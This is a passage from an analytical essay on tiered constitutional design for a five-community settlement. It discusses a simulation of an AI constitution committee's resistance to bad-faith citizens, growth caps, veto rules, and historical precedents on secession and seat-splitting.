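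Ghoroghi has not tested this design, but two limits of this kind would suit a growth cap. The communities could adjust a working cap fairly easily within a range that was much harder to change. In the example, measurement can also alter an entrenched rule. The written limit is 28°C, but the verifier would in effect enforce 27°C with a margin of one degree and 26°C with a margin of two. The verifier updates its margin every week, and Ghoroghi wants outsiders to be able to inspect and challenge it.

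### Recording disagreement

Beltoft and colleagues are designing a constitution for national AI models, with Denmark as their example. They would mark each provision with one of three labels:

- **Settled**: deliberation has produced text to which nobody has a serious objection.
- **Contested**: a group still disagrees about values after informed discussion. The constitution records the group's version beside the main one, with the same standing.
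- **Underdetermined**: the constitution deliberately leaves the question to whoever applies it.

A record of dissent gives later reformers a draft to start from. It can also expose capture, for example if one group's position always loses. For the growth cap, the label would show E's members that the others remembered their objection. But E can't grow by both 10% and 20% a year, so somebody must still choose which version to enforce.

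Beltoft and colleagues tested the process in a simulation with 1,000 citizens and a committee of 50. Developers of the AI model hold half of the committee's seats, and randomly drawn citizens hold the rest. Citizens propose provisions, some of them harmful, and the committee admits a provision if at least half of its members vote for it. Honest members vote correctly 85% of the time, and bad actors vote for harmful provisions 95% of the time. A run counts as a success if at least 90% of the provisions in the constitution are harmless.

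At least 95% of runs succeed with up to 55% bad actors among citizens when those actors mainly propose harmful provisions, and with up to 80% when they instead flood the committee with false claims of disagreement. In summary, Beltoft and colleagues say the process withstands 50% bad actors among citizens if 75% of the committee acts in good faith.

That condition does most of the work. Every developer in the simulation is honest, so developers supply 50 of the 75 percentage points, and honest citizens supply the other 25. Let *x* be the share of the committee that acts in bad faith. The expected share of votes for a harmful provision is:

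0.15(1 − *x*) + 0.95*x*

This reaches one half when *x* is about 44%. The middle column of the table below comes from this formula, and the last column gives the simulation's results under a mixture of both attacks.

| Seats held by developers | Bad actors among citizens at which a typical committee admits harmful provisions | Median share of harmless provisions when at least 75% of citizens are bad actors |
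|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 0% |
| 25% | 58% | 0% |
| 50% | 88% | 58% |
| 75% | Never | 100% |

With three quarters of the seats, honest developers can outvote the citizens even if every citizen is a bad actor. Beltoft and colleagues acknowledge that this reduces the citizens' real power. But if developers could be corrupt too, and half of the citizens acted in bad faith, about ten dishonest developers out of 25 would be enough for a typical committee to admit harmful provisions. A pluralist settlement has no group that everyone could trust to fill the developers' seats, because all five communities have a stake in the rules.

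The simulation also sets easier conditions than real politics would, because bad actors don't coordinate and the committee keeps the same members throughout. In another respect it may be too harsh, because nobody can repeal a harmful provision once the committee has admitted it. The simulation makes one in five newly settled provisions permanent at random, so it does not test whether people can choose well which rules to fix.

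The flooding attack left the constitution mostly harmless but kept many harmless proposals out of it. The committee could consider just 20 items a round, so on average only 40% of the harmless proposals got in before the simulation ended. A settlement's tribunal could develop a similar backlog if any community could demand a ruling on the correct tier for every proposal.

### Tiers for the five communities

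The founders need a way to decide which rules belong on the top tier. *Justification by constitution and tiered constitutional design?* (2024) suggests entrenching a minimum core of democracy, because reasonable people disagree about it less than about ordinary constitutional rules. The ban on attack easily passes this test, but the growth cap fails because E has a serious case against the 10% figure. Yet removing the cap could be the hardest mistake to reverse, because E could then outnumber everyone else within weeks.

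Splitting each rule into a fixed part and an open part would ease this conflict. One possible arrangement, with invented figures, is:

| Rule | Needs all five communities | Needs four of the five |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on attack | Repealing or narrowing the ban | Adding acts to the definition of "attack", if any community whose conduct this would newly forbid agrees |
| Right to leave | Nothing, because nobody may reduce the right | Extending the right, with a trial period during which four communities can undo the change |
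| Growth cap | Setting it below 8% or above 12% | Setting it anywhere from 8% to 12% |
| Tribunal | Changing how it gets its judges or what it may decide | Changing its procedures |

Changing the definition of a person or a community, or moving a rule to a lower tier, would require all five to agree. Otherwise E's opponents or its allies could weaken a protection and then remove it.

Under this arrangement, A, B, C and D could lower the cap to 8% without E's agreement if they found 10% dangerous, but they could not cut it to zero. E could raise the cap to 12% by persuading three of the others. E would outnumber the other four after about 38 years at 8%, 29 years at 10% or 24 years at 12%, but this would not give it extra votes on amendments.

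As with any unanimity rule, a single community could keep the 12% upper limit in place forever, even if it turned out to be far too low for minds like E's. The founders would also have to choose the range knowing very little about what E might become. A wider range would leave more room to correct their mistakes but would protect both sides less.

### Can E split its way past the tiers?

Suppose the rules say "four fifths of the communities" instead of naming the five. If E splits into eight, there are twelve communities, and raising the working cap takes ten consents, two more than E can supply. Eight would be enough under a two-thirds rule. But if E splits into sixteen, there are twenty communities, and E can supply the sixteen consents needed by itself. This tactic doesn't work on the parts of the table that need everyone's consent, because A, B, C and D each keep a veto.

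Canada's usual procedure would slow E down because it counts population as well as provinces. Even with sixteen parts, E could not meet the population requirement until about year 29. Nigeria's constitution guards against such splitting more directly, by placing the rules on creating new states among the provisions that are hardest to amend. Military governments had raised the number of states to 36 by decree.

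The UN shows how giving named members a veto can work. In 1944 the Soviet Union asked for a General Assembly seat for each of its sixteen republics. It settled for three, so Ukraine and Belarus had votes while Moscow still controlled them. The extra seats did not bring extra vetoes. When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, its fifteen successor states all had or soon gained seats, but only Russia inherited the veto.

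The settlement could likewise give each founding community one consent, to be shared with any communities that split from it. E could then divide into any number of communities without gaining a vote. But some of E's members might leave sincerely, because they hated its government and wanted to grow slowly. If their new community had to share E's consent, E's larger population would outvote them on every amendment. If the founding communities could grant newcomers a separate consent, A, B, C and D would probably grant it to E's critics and refuse it to E's friends.

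E could also send its members into the other communities, as the Alliance members in Northern Ireland moved to the unionist side for one vote. After 38 years, when E has two thirds of the population, each of the other four has about a twelfth if they are equal in size. To raise the working cap, E would need majorities in three of them, which would take slightly more than three eighths of its members. Changing the rules that need all five would take slightly more than half. The other communities could make newcomers wait some years before they voted on amendments. If the wait was long, the newcomers would have time to acquire their own interests in A or B and might no longer vote as E wished.
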